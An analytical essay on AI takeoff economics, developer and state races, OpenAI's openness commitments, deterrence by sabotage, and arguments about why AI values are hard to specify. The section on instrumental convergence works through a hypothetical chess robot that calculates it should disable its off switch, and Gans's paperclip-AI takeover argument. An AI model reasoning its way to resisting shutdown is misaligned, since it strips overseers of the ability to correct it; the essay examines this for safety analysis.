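William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who won the Nobel prize in 2018, searched economic statistics for signs of an approaching takeoff. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), he defined a singularity as a point after which growth rises sharply because improvements in computing and AI cascade through the economy. He thought the key question was how easily information technology can replace other inputs.

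Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, cheaper computers lead firms to spend a larger share of their money on them, so the fastest-improving part of the economy grows in importance. If it is below 1, that share shrinks, and the economy depends increasingly on whatever computers cannot replace. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post in which Hanson discussed the paper, gives the assumptions of a typical simulation: a constant supply of labour, technology that makes capital 10 per cent more productive each year, and an elasticity of 1.25. In that simulation, growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation stays constant.

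Capital's share of income can take a very long time to rise. In a simplified model with one kind of capital and an elasticity of 1.25, the ratio of capital's income to labour's rises with only the 0.2 power of effective capital per worker. For capital's share to go from a third to nine-tenths, this ratio must rise 18-fold, so effective capital per worker must rise by a factor of 18⁵, or nearly two million. If better technology alone raised effective capital per worker by 10 per cent a year, this would take about 150 years. Investment in more machines would reduce that time.

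Nordhaus derived six predictions and compared them with official American statistics.

| Prediction if a singularity is approaching | What the data showed | Right direction? |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing | No |
| Capital's share of income rises towards 100 per cent | It was rising slowly | Yes |
| Capital goods get cheaper faster and faster | Outside computing, prices fell only slowly | No |
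| The capital stock grows faster than output | It was shrinking relative to output | No |
| Information technology makes up more of the capital stock | Its share was rising slowly | Yes |
| Wage growth speeds up | It was slowing | No |

Two of Nordhaus's six tests passed, and neither of the trends they measured was moving quickly. According to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, he concluded that there would be no singularity before 2100. He published a revised version of his paper in a journal in 2021.

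The results are evidence against the view that the acceleration had already begun. They are much weaker evidence against Bostrom's scenario, in which the economy might look ordinary until a machine reached human level and only then change quickly. Nordhaus was testing for a gradual process that should show signs decades in advance. His data also predate commercial large language models, so newer results could differ.

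### What happens if machines do the research

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, first circulated in 2017, considered the possibility that AI might automate research itself, which Nordhaus's tests were least suited to detect. They distinguished two kinds of growth explosion. In the milder kind, the growth rate rises without limit but stays finite on any given date, while in the stronger kind, output becomes infinite in finite time.

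Automating the production of goods can produce the milder one. If machines do all the work, output is Y = AK, where A is the level of technology and K is capital, and the economy grows at the rate

growth of A + sA − δ

where s is the share of output that people invest and δ is the rate at which machines wear out. Suppose that technology improves by 2 per cent a year, people invest 20 per cent of output, 5 per cent of machines wear out each year, and A starts at 0.4. The economy grows by 5 per cent. Once A has doubled, it grows by 13 per cent, but at 2 per cent a year that doubling takes 35 years. What an economist calls explosive can be very slow by Bostrom's standards.

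The stronger kind depends on what economists call the idea production function, which relates new discoveries to the effort spent on research and to what people already know. With human researchers, L, it is

dA/dt = L × A^φ

The exponent φ measures how existing knowledge affects the search for more. Past discoveries make new ones easier to find if φ is positive and harder if it is negative. A fixed number of researchers can produce an explosion only if φ is greater than 1.

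If machines replace the researchers, K takes the place of L. Capital grows along with technology, so the equation behaves roughly like

dA/dt = A^(1+φ)

and φ need only be greater than 0. With φ = 0.5 and technology starting at 1, the machines reach a level of 4 after one unit of time, 16 after 1.5 units and 400 after 1.9, and the formula gives infinity at 2. A fixed human workforce with the same φ has reached only 3.8 by time 1.9, and its level stays finite for ever.

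Studies of industries from farming to semiconductors put φ well below 1, which rules out an explosion from a fixed human workforce but not from machines, for which the threshold is 0. That lower threshold assumes that capital keeps growing. If chip factories can't keep up, K is fixed, as L was, and the threshold returns to 1 unless better algorithms also make each machine a better researcher.

### The tasks that machines can't do

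Aghion and colleagues' best-known objection is that when machines can do most research tasks but not all of them, growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". This applies an idea from the economist William Baumol, who observed that as some industries become more productive, the others take up a growing share of costs. *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, gives the example of televisions and food, which became cheap, while healthcare and education stayed labour-intensive and absorbed more of people's income.

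Suppose a research project takes 100 hours of human work, all of which must be done, and machines can do 90 hours' worth of it faster than people can. People still need 10 hours for the rest, so the project can never go more than ten times faster, however good the machines become.

| Machine speed on the tasks it can do | Project speed-up, 90% automated | 99% automated | 100% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
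| 10 times human | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 100 times human | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 1,000 times human | 9.9 | 91 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 100 | Unlimited |

When machines do 90 per cent of the work on a project, accelerating them from 10 to 1,000 times human speed less than doubles the speed of the project. Automating most of the remaining tasks helps far more.

The bottleneck argument is sound, but the limit it sets on the speed of research may be high. Kokotajlo's reasoning implies that research at ten times its present speed would be enough to make a short lead very valuable. Laboratories could also move staff to the tasks machines cannot do, and later machines may be able to do some of those tasks. The bottleneck rules out an explosion only if some essential part of research stays slow permanently.

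### Gans and the AI's own control problem

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, asked whether a machine would want to improve itself at all. Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, considered the standard thought experiment in which a superintelligence with the sole goal of making paperclips turns the whole world's resources into paperclips. His argument runs roughly as follows:

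1. To take over the world's resources, the paperclip AI needs more power than it has.
2. To get that power, it must create another AI that is good at acquiring it.
3. It can't control a more powerful AI any better than people can.
4. The new AI might then take the resources that the first one wanted for paperclips.

A machine that cared only about paperclips and foresaw all this would therefore refrain. Gans introduced the argument in a blog post, *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?*, where he admitted that it was preliminary and had not been peer reviewed. A published version appeared in 2026.

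The argument depends mostly on the second premise, and Gans limits the result to certain designs for self-improvement. An AI might instead copy itself or edit its own code piece by piece, keeping its goal. Yudkowsky had argued in 2008 that it need not start from scratch. The third premise is also doubtful, because something much cleverer than people might solve a control problem that people couldn't. And in practice the decision may not be the AI's, since a company can train a stronger successor regardless of the current model's goal. In *AI and the paperclip problem*, an article for the economics site VoxEU, Gans concluded that the greater danger was a person who builds an AI to acquire power and succeeds.

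### Power without growth

Nordhaus and Aghion's group were trying to explain the growth of a whole economy. Their equations don't distinguish between a thousand firms sharing the gain and a single firm having it all. They also leave out war. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was too small to notice in the growth rates of 1945. It cost about $2 billion, a little under 1 per cent of one year's American output.

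Hanson addressed the lone project directly, but he was mostly thinking of markets, where a project has to sell something to win. Shulman worried that a state might disarm its rivals, which doesn't require a boom.

The most recent economic model, in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), allows for rapid progress without a sudden takeoff. It distinguishes "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. Narrow capabilities could accelerate without broad ones, mostly in work that is easy to check, such as software and mathematics. National statistics might then show very little of this progress. The paper cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

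### How strong the loop was in 2026

By 2026 AI was plainly helping to improve AI, and the dispute had moved on to how much. In a note published by METR (2026), an American organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two of the nine researchers who built a model of how AI speeds up AI research complained that people used "recursive self-improvement" to mean quite different things. Some meant any feedback from AI to better AI, while others meant growth faster than exponential, or research with no humans involved. The nine avoided the term and tried to estimate when the feedback would be strong enough for progress to speed up with no growth in staff or computing power.

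They did this by multiplying three numbers. The first is the return to research, meaning how fast algorithms improve compared with how fast research effort grows. They put it at 1, because both had roughly tripled each year. The second, e, is the proportion by which research effort rises when AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmark scores. The third is the number of points that better algorithms add to the index, about 6.5 for each unit increase in the logarithm of efficiency. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

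1 × e × 6.5 > 1

which requires e to be at least 0.15. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so replacing the older model with the newer would have to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent.

The paper's rough estimate of the true figure is 9 per cent. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive in early 2026, whereas the benefit had been doubtful a year earlier. Over that period, the company's models gained 16 points. On the paper's estimate, the loop was too weak to sustain an acceleration.

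Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the result is fragile. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would be about 4 per cent per point. But Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold each year. Replacing the threefold figure in the formula with this estimate, and changing nothing else, lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent per point implied by the fourfold gain. Neither the benefit per point nor the threshold is known well enough to settle the matter, and they expect the benefit per point to be rising.

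Evidence from the laboratories mostly shows that they are using AI more. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. An OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, shows daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing per researcher in February 2026 to roughly $600 by late August. Both figures measure activity, which can increase without discoveries coming any faster. Anthropic's comparison of research decisions is a better sign of whether research is speeding up. Its model Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, against 50 per cent for the models of 2025.

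METR tested discovery more directly with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as little time as possible. Contestants had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1 per cent speedup had taken about 16 hours of human work, then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a highly optimised version. The Decoder reported that the models made only small contributions.

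*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI that works on AI research to a robot in an orchard. The robot quickly picks the apples within its reach, which are the easier improvements, and leaves the rest for people or a taller robot. If that is right, each new model brings a burst of progress that soon slows.

Bottlenecks could also stop a real acceleration after it has begun. Cunningham and colleagues imagine a training method with two necessary parts, of which AI can improve only one. If each part starts out using half the computing power, then even reducing the improvable part's share to zero only doubles the efficiency of the whole method. Better algorithms may also show their benefits only in larger training runs, which would make progress depend on the supply of chips and electricity. In America, local opposition led companies to cancel at least 20 data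 centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Even a direct measurement of speed wouldn't show whether an acceleration had started. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), that depends on a number similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic. It compares how strongly improvements in AI feed into further improvements with how quickly further progress gets harder. When the number exceeds 1, improvements build on one another. A field can progress rapidly below 1 because of money and hardware, or pass 1 before anybody notices a change of pace.

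Expectations about timing have moved closer to the economists'. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation concerned with risks from AI, says that few people now find an overnight takeoff plausible, because experiments and training runs take time, though it thinks a takeoff could happen within months. Despite its low estimate, the METR note does not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues add that such an acceleration could turn small differences in technical skill between companies into large differences in what their systems can do.

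## From one dominant system to competing companies and states

In the scenario that worried Bostrom most, the AI system holds the decisive strategic advantage, and the people who built it fare no better than anybody else. Developers have a reason to race only if they think they can keep control of the system and use the lead themselves, so people who studied races had to treat the developer as a possible winner. Within a few years, most discussions treated a country as the possible winner instead, and "advantage" usually meant something more ordinary than superintelligence.

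### A race between developers

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a small mathematical model of a race to create the first powerful AI. The journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016. The rules are simple:

1. Each of n teams has a capability, c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and µ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
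3. The team with the highest c − s finishes first.
4. Its AI works as intended with probability s. Otherwise there is a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the others. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much capability matters compared with shortcuts. When µ is close to 0, the teams are almost equally capable, so they all drop precautions, which is the only way to get ahead.

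Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone. Suppose first that nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

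s × e/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en)

up to a maximum of 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − s.

For two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2, the formula gives s = 1, so there is no risk. If each team learns its own capability but not its rival's, the equilibrium changes to s = c/2. Weaker teams then choose lower safety levels, and a winner with a capability of 1.4 chooses a safety level of 0.7 and runs a 30 per cent risk.

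If both teams know both capabilities, the size of the leader's advantage limits how safe it can be while still winning. Suppose the leader's capability is 1.4 and its rival's is 1.0. The leader can set its safety level no higher than 0.4. The rival could then catch up only by dropping every precaution, and certain disaster is no better for it than losing. So the leader wins, with a 60 per cent risk of disaster. Averaged over all the capabilities the two teams might have, the risk is 33 per cent when each team knows only its own capability and 42 per cent when both teams know both.

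With µ still at 2, the paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster for other races:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity always makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With the importance of capability set at µ = 5 and enmity at e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3 per cent for two teams to 1.3 per cent for five, because only weak teams take chances and it is unlikely that all five are weak.

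Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race was safest when no team knew how capable it or its rivals were. They thought AI research in 2013 was close to that case, since organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. By 2026 developers were publishing comparisons with their rivals' models at almost every release, which is closer to the case where all teams know each other's capabilities.

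The model assumes that every precaution slows a team down and that only the first AI matters. But some precautions don't put a team at a disadvantage, because customers don't want a product that ignores its instructions. Each team also chooses only once, so the model can't show whether rivals might hold back because they expect to deal with each other again. The percentages aren't forecasts, but they do show how teams that all dread a disaster can still run a serious risk of one.

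The paper's remedies follow from the algebra. Teams could merge, which reduces n, or build trust and share technology, which reduces e. Funders could also favour lines of research where cutting corners brings little advantage.

### OpenAI and the case for openness

In December 2015 a group of researchers and investors founded OpenAI as a non-profit, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs and $1 billion in pledges. The founders said they would strongly encourage staff to publish papers and code, and would share any patents with the world (OpenAI 2015). Musk's reason for sharing the technology came from the argument about a dominant power. He told an interviewer that if everyone had AI, no single person or small group could have "AI superpower".

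The founders' promise, as Conn (2015) reproduced it in *OpenAI Announced* for the Future of Life Institute on the day of the announcement, was that AI should be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's website omits "safely" and ends at "as possible".

Bostrom considered whether wide distribution was safe in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a paper he circulated in 2016 and published the next year. He separated the control problem from what he called the political problem, which is getting whoever controls an AI to use it for the common good. He agreed with Musk that openness would probably help with the political problem, because a small group would be less likely to capture all the benefits. But he expected it to make the control problem worse.

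His main example was a safety mechanism that takes six months to design and test after the rest of the system is finished. A developer with a comfortable lead can pause to do this work. If everyone has the same algorithms, several teams will be close behind, and a less careful team will overtake any leader that pauses. A leader could therefore use a six-month lead to make its system safer, as well as to overpower its rivals as in the argument about lags. A tight race would also rule out any safety measure that made a system much slower.

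The number of teams near the front matters because it takes only one to go ahead without safeguards. If ten rivals each had an independent 10 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of them would is about 65 per cent.

Bostrom doubted that many AI systems of similar ability would keep each other in check. Competition among *Homo sapiens* did little to protect the other human species that once shared the planet, he argued, and systems built from the same public code might all have the same flaw. He also thought openness could favor either large organizations or small groups. When everybody has the algorithms, the advantage goes to whoever can afford the most computing power, mostly existing governments and large companies. But if only one insight is missing, openness gives a small group a better chance of finding it first.

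OpenAI's history fits the first possibility better. In 2019 it set up a company that could pay investors a limited return, saying it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff. Publishing an algorithm does not give others the computing power to use it on a large scale.

Bostrom favoured openness about safety techniques and a project's goals, and he wanted outsiders to be able to supervise its plans. People who worked on AI safety disagreed about how much openness to support beyond that, as Krakovna (2016) observed in *Clopen AI*. Many of them feared that a few people would decide what values an AGI should have. This concern is a good reason not to treat a lead as safe merely because the leader has time to be careful.

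By April 2018 OpenAI had moved some way towards Bostrom's position. In its Charter, OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce how much it published. It also promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, and to start helping that project. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

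This clause is almost a direct application of the race model, since it takes a team out of the race and has it help the winner. However, OpenAI named nobody outside the company to decide whether a rival was safety-conscious enough, and left the details to case-by-case agreements. The promise also didn't cover a careless rival, the case that worried Bostrom. In the meantime, the Charter committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, so OpenAI might tighten the race that it hoped to stop in its final stage.

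In 2023, OpenAI still cited the clause as a safeguard in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. Its new statement of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), did not include the promise. Altman expected that OpenAI would at times have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles*, took this to mean that the company would no longer step aside for a rival. Altman didn't mention the Charter or explicitly withdraw the promise. Collaboration before "proceeding further" could be a stronger commitment than the old one if it meant a joint pause, but he didn't say what would trigger one.

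### What governments meant by advantage

In a 2017 talk, the political scientist Allan Dafoe applied the older argument to states. He thought that superhuman AI in strategically important fields was likely within decades, that it could destabilise international politics, and that someone needed to develop an "AI grand strategy". Governments were already writing AI strategies, but these mostly covered other issues.

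On 20 July 2017, nine months after the White House published its report on AI, China's State Council released a plan for the years to 2030. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives its stated purposes, which include building a "first-mover advantage" and protecting national security. The targets show what the State Council had in mind:

| Year | Intended position | Core AI industry | Related industries |
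|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and uses | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | The world's primary centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

These are targets for an industrial policy. The State Council wanted AI in factories, hospitals, courts and the armed forces, and hoped it would help with an ageing population. It admitted that China lacked major original results in theory and was behind in high-end chips. It also wanted AI to be "safe, reliable, and controllable", and planned to have ways of assessing its security by 2025. Being first in this plan means having the leading companies and researchers, with no point at which the winner becomes unbeatable.

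Vladimir Putin sounded much closer to Bostrom when he told Russian students on 1 September 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. He added that it would be undesirable for anyone to gain a monopoly, and that Russia would share its knowledge if it came first. Journalists repeated the first remark far more often than the second. That first remark is very weak evidence about Russian strategy, because Putin didn't explain how a lead in AI would let a country rule the world.

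In July 2017, Greg Allen and Taniel Chan of Harvard's Belfer Center gave a more careful account in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*. They argued that AI could change national security as much as nuclear weapons or aircraft had, by affecting military, information and economic superiority. A country might gain, for example, from cheap autonomous weapons, faster analysis of intelligence or a more productive economy. They wrote the study for Jason Matheny, then the director of IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services. Matheny had earlier studied existential risk at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. But the study's argument didn't depend on superintelligence, because improvements in existing kinds of AI would be enough to have these effects.

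Congress created the National Security Commission on AI in 2018. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, chaired it, and Matheny was one of the commissioners. The commission's final report, in 2021, warned that the United States was unprepared for Chinese competition. According to Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the commission recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI, closer ties with commercial suppliers and tighter export controls on the machines that make chips. It also wanted to keep the country at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. Unlike a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense, which has to be won only once, the United States would have to renew this lead with every new generation of chips.

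The two meanings came together after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Transformer reports that the idea became popular among Biden administration officials that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly and would give lasting dominance to the first country to have it. The administration had already restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, and this idea gave it another reason to do so. Even a short delay for China might matter enormously if the first country to reach AGI would stay ahead.

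Several officials who took over in 2025 rejected that reasoning. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction. David Sacks, who led the administration's AI policy at the time, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". He saw chip exports as a way to win, whereas a government that believed the race had a finish line would want to restrict them. Both administrations talked about beating China, but they disagreed about what winning meant.

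### The argument about race rhetoric

Some researchers were already worried about the language of a race in 2017. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University described three dangers. Talk of a race could do harm even if nobody was racing, because it encourages people to see AI as a contest between enemies and makes cooperation on governance harder. A real race would give developers a reason to cut corners on safety and could increase the risk of conflict. If somebody won, a small group might gain far too much power. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh urged researchers to present AI as a shared project in everybody's interest.

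Ó hÉigeartaigh had discussed the race model with Armstrong and his co-authors while they were developing it, and the model shows one way that exaggerating a rival's progress could do harm. When enmity is 1 and each team knows the other's capability, the leader sets its safety level equal to the gap in capability. A leader who is 0.8 ahead can keep the risk of disaster to 20 per cent. If an alarmist persuades that leader that the gap is only 0.1, it will accept a 90 per cent risk to stay ahead.

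Security analysts replied that the competition was real whatever people called it. *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race*, published in April 2018 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, described clear military competition among the United States, China and Russia. China already had its plan, and the Pentagon's Project Maven was already using algorithms in the campaign against Islamic State. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had never denied any of this, and wrote that race rhetoric partly reflected real changes in strategy.

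But competition over AI need not be for a single prize. CNAS's *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) compared AI with electricity and the combustion engine, which changed the balance of power without giving one country a monopoly. Another CNAS article, *The Algorithms of August* (2018), predicted many arms races, as different countries and some armed groups developed different uses of AI. On this view, governments are right to compete, even though no single race will decide everything.

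The evidence about China supports that distinction. According to Transformer's article, which draws on work by Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, China's main AI strategy, AI+, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The country's five-year plan of March 2026 includes only a cautious line about exploring ways to develop general AI. Beijing also had not put the country's computing power under central control, as one would expect if it were rushing to build a superintelligence. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI said they wanted to build AGI, but their companies had far less money than their American competitors.

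American companies also had reasons to exaggerate competition from China. Altman reportedly told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate about Chinese competition while arguing against restrictions on facial recognition.

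China could still race for superintelligence. Its public plans may not include secret projects, and its government may decide to join in if it sees a rival racing. Transformer quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh calling the race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", one that could become self-fulfilling. Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) published a collection of essays from Cambridge with the same warning. The history of chip controls gives the warning some support, since the controls gave Beijing a strong reason to develop its own suppliers. It is much harder to show that slogans caused the rivalry, because military and commercial motives already existed.

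### Sabotage and dialogue

A government that believes in a decisive strategic advantage has to consider what its rivals will do if they believe in it too. Those rivals would have to act before the leader gained the advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, starts from this problem. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, and Wang was then the head of Scale AI, which supplied data to AI companies and the Pentagon. Two months earlier, Wang had bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Donald Trump that America must win the AI war.

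The paper nevertheless argued against an American crash programme to build a superintelligence. Its reasoning has four steps:

1. If one state builds a superintelligence and keeps control of it, every other state is at its mercy.
2. If it loses control, every state is in danger, including the builder.
3. Either way, rivals have good reason to stop the project before it succeeds, by spying, cyberattacks on training runs or, in the last resort, attacks on data centres.
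4. Because each state knows this, none can expect a bid for dominance to succeed, so none should try.

Hendrycks and his co-authors called the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They combined it with measures to keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and with ordinary economic and military competition. Their strategy brought superintelligence back into the debate about competition between states, along with Bostrom's fear that its makers might lose control of it.

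The third step is the weakest. A state must notice a dangerous project before it is too late, and a takeoff lasting days would give it very little time. Satellites might reveal a new data centre but not a better algorithm. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an unmistakable attack, while this kind requires a state to strike first, on uncertain evidence, at what might be an ordinary commercial system. Two governments that disagreed about where ordinary development ended could start the war that the threat was meant to prevent. The argument is more convincing if a takeoff lasts years, but then rivals also have time to catch up, so the advantage is less likely to be decisive.

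States could also try to agree on limits. Anyone who thinks a race is likely to end in sabotage or loss of control should want an agreement, even with an enemy, provided each side can verify that the other is complying. AI projects are harder to count than missiles, but one big enough to worry negotiators would probably need many chips and a lot of electricity, which inspectors could look for.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. The two countries announced further talks in September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that Washington had announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with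 another exchange due by November. The Chinese statement, issued a day later, called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The different names may only reflect diplomatic habit, but they match an older pattern in which Americans debated AI as a race with a finish line while Chinese policy treated it as a matter of industry.

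The two governments had agreed to talk but had not announced any limits on what either could build. The race model gives one reason to welcome even a modest channel for communicating about incidents. In the model, reducing enmity always lowers the risk of disaster, and such a channel could reduce enmity without revealing to either side exactly how far behind the other is.

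## Why giving an AI human values was argued to be hard

In the race model, a team that takes every precaution gets an AI that works as intended. Omohundro, Yudkowsky and Bostrom doubted that anyone knew what those precautions were. They argued that being intelligent does not give a machine good goals, and that a machine with almost any goal has reasons to resist interference. They also thought that human values were too complicated to write down, and that a weak machine's good behaviour was poor evidence that a stronger one would behave well.

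### Intelligence without good goals

Bostrom (2012) named the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. He wrote that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal", meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. His examples of such goals included calculating the digits of pi for ever and counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

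Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean only skill at prediction, planning and finding the means to an end. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, and so would rather suffer agony on a Tuesday than a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thought the man irrational. Bostrom took no position on that, because such a man could still plan brilliantly. Similarly, there might be moral truths that move anyone who fully grasps them, but a machine could be superb at planning and lack what it needs to grasp them.

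Bostrom allowed some exceptions to the thesis. A very simple system could not hold very complicated goals, and an intelligent system that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He added in a footnote that the thesis does not make it easy to give a superintelligence any particular goal. It only rules out the idea that greater intelligence necessarily makes a machine kind.

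Some researchers still doubt that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. One is the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whose 2024 interview is quoted in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025). In 2022 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon gave a reason for doubting orthogonality. They argued that a machine needs general intelligence to outwit everybody, but that a generally intelligent machine could also evaluate whether its goals were worth having.

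The usual reply is that a machine would need some standard by which to judge its goals. A machine whose only standard was paperclip production would approve of its goal of making paperclips. *Machines learning values* (Petersen 2020) raises the same difficulty about machines that learn their values, since comparing two supposedly final values seems to require a further standard. Reflection might improve a machine that already had some decent values, as it sometimes improves people, but it is hard to see how it could give decent values to a machine that had none.

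### Why different goals lead to similar behaviour

Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist, had already argued that a machine with a harmless goal could do harm. In *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), he described several "drives", by which he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In a March 2008 conference talk, which he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot that cares only about chess. The robot can't play chess if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. More computing power would help it play better. It would improve its abilities, because a faster algorithm would help in every future game, but it would protect its goal, because a change that made it prefer draughts would ruin its whole future by its present standards.

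In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro recalled that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with this reasoning, but some people at his lectures had stood up, red in the face, to object.

Bostrom thought the word "drive" was misleading because it suggests an urge. He pointed out that people have good reasons to file their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. His instrumental convergence thesis was that some intermediate goals would help with a wide range of final goals and situations, and are therefore "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He listed staying in operation, keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

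Bostrom wrote that the instrumental convergence thesis holds for "many" agents, but readers have sometimes taken it to cover all of them. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), applies it to every superintelligent system, whatever its final goals. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an exception, an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, which would not try to acquire more. Bostrom also described agents that would change their own goals, for instance so that others could trust them to keep a bargain.

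An ordinary goal gives an agent a reason to resist being switched off, but the agent must weigh that reason against how much resisting would set back the goal. Suppose the chess robot will play 1,000 more games if it is left on, but there is a 10 per cent chance that its owner will switch it off before it plays any. If it does nothing, it can expect to play 900 games. Suppose also that it can always disable the switch, but doing so takes as long as 20 games. It can then expect to play 980, so it disables the switch. If the chance of a shutdown is only 1 per cent, it can expect 990 games by doing nothing, so it leaves the switch alone.

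### Complex and fragile values

Neither thesis shows that good goals are hard to supply. Arbital's *Complexity of value* acknowledges that if goodness were simple to program, people could build a good machine almost as easily as a paperclip machine. Yudkowsky tried to show that it was not simple. In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky, 2011), he described the problem as solvable, "but not simply or trivially so", and recommended that a machine learn human values in detail.

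Complexity here means the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. The first million digits of pi look random, but they have low complexity because a short program can print them. *Complexity of value*, an Arbital entry, contrasts the digits with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things worth having for their own sake, which includes life, knowledge, beauty, friendship and freedom. According to the entry, nobody could fit that list into one page of code, although nobody can settle whether value is complex without first settling what value is.

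In *Value is Fragile*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky further claimed that any future without "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals" would contain almost nothing of worth. One of his examples was a species with nearly all human values but much less capacity for boredom. It might spend most of its resources replaying a single perfect experience with trivial variations.

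Whether he was right depends on how well one good can make up for the lack of another. Suppose a machine has 100 units of resources to divide between two goods, x and y, but its makers included only x in its objective. It puts all 100 units into x.

| How the goods combine | Value if the machine splits resources equally | Value if it spends everything on x |
|---|---|---|
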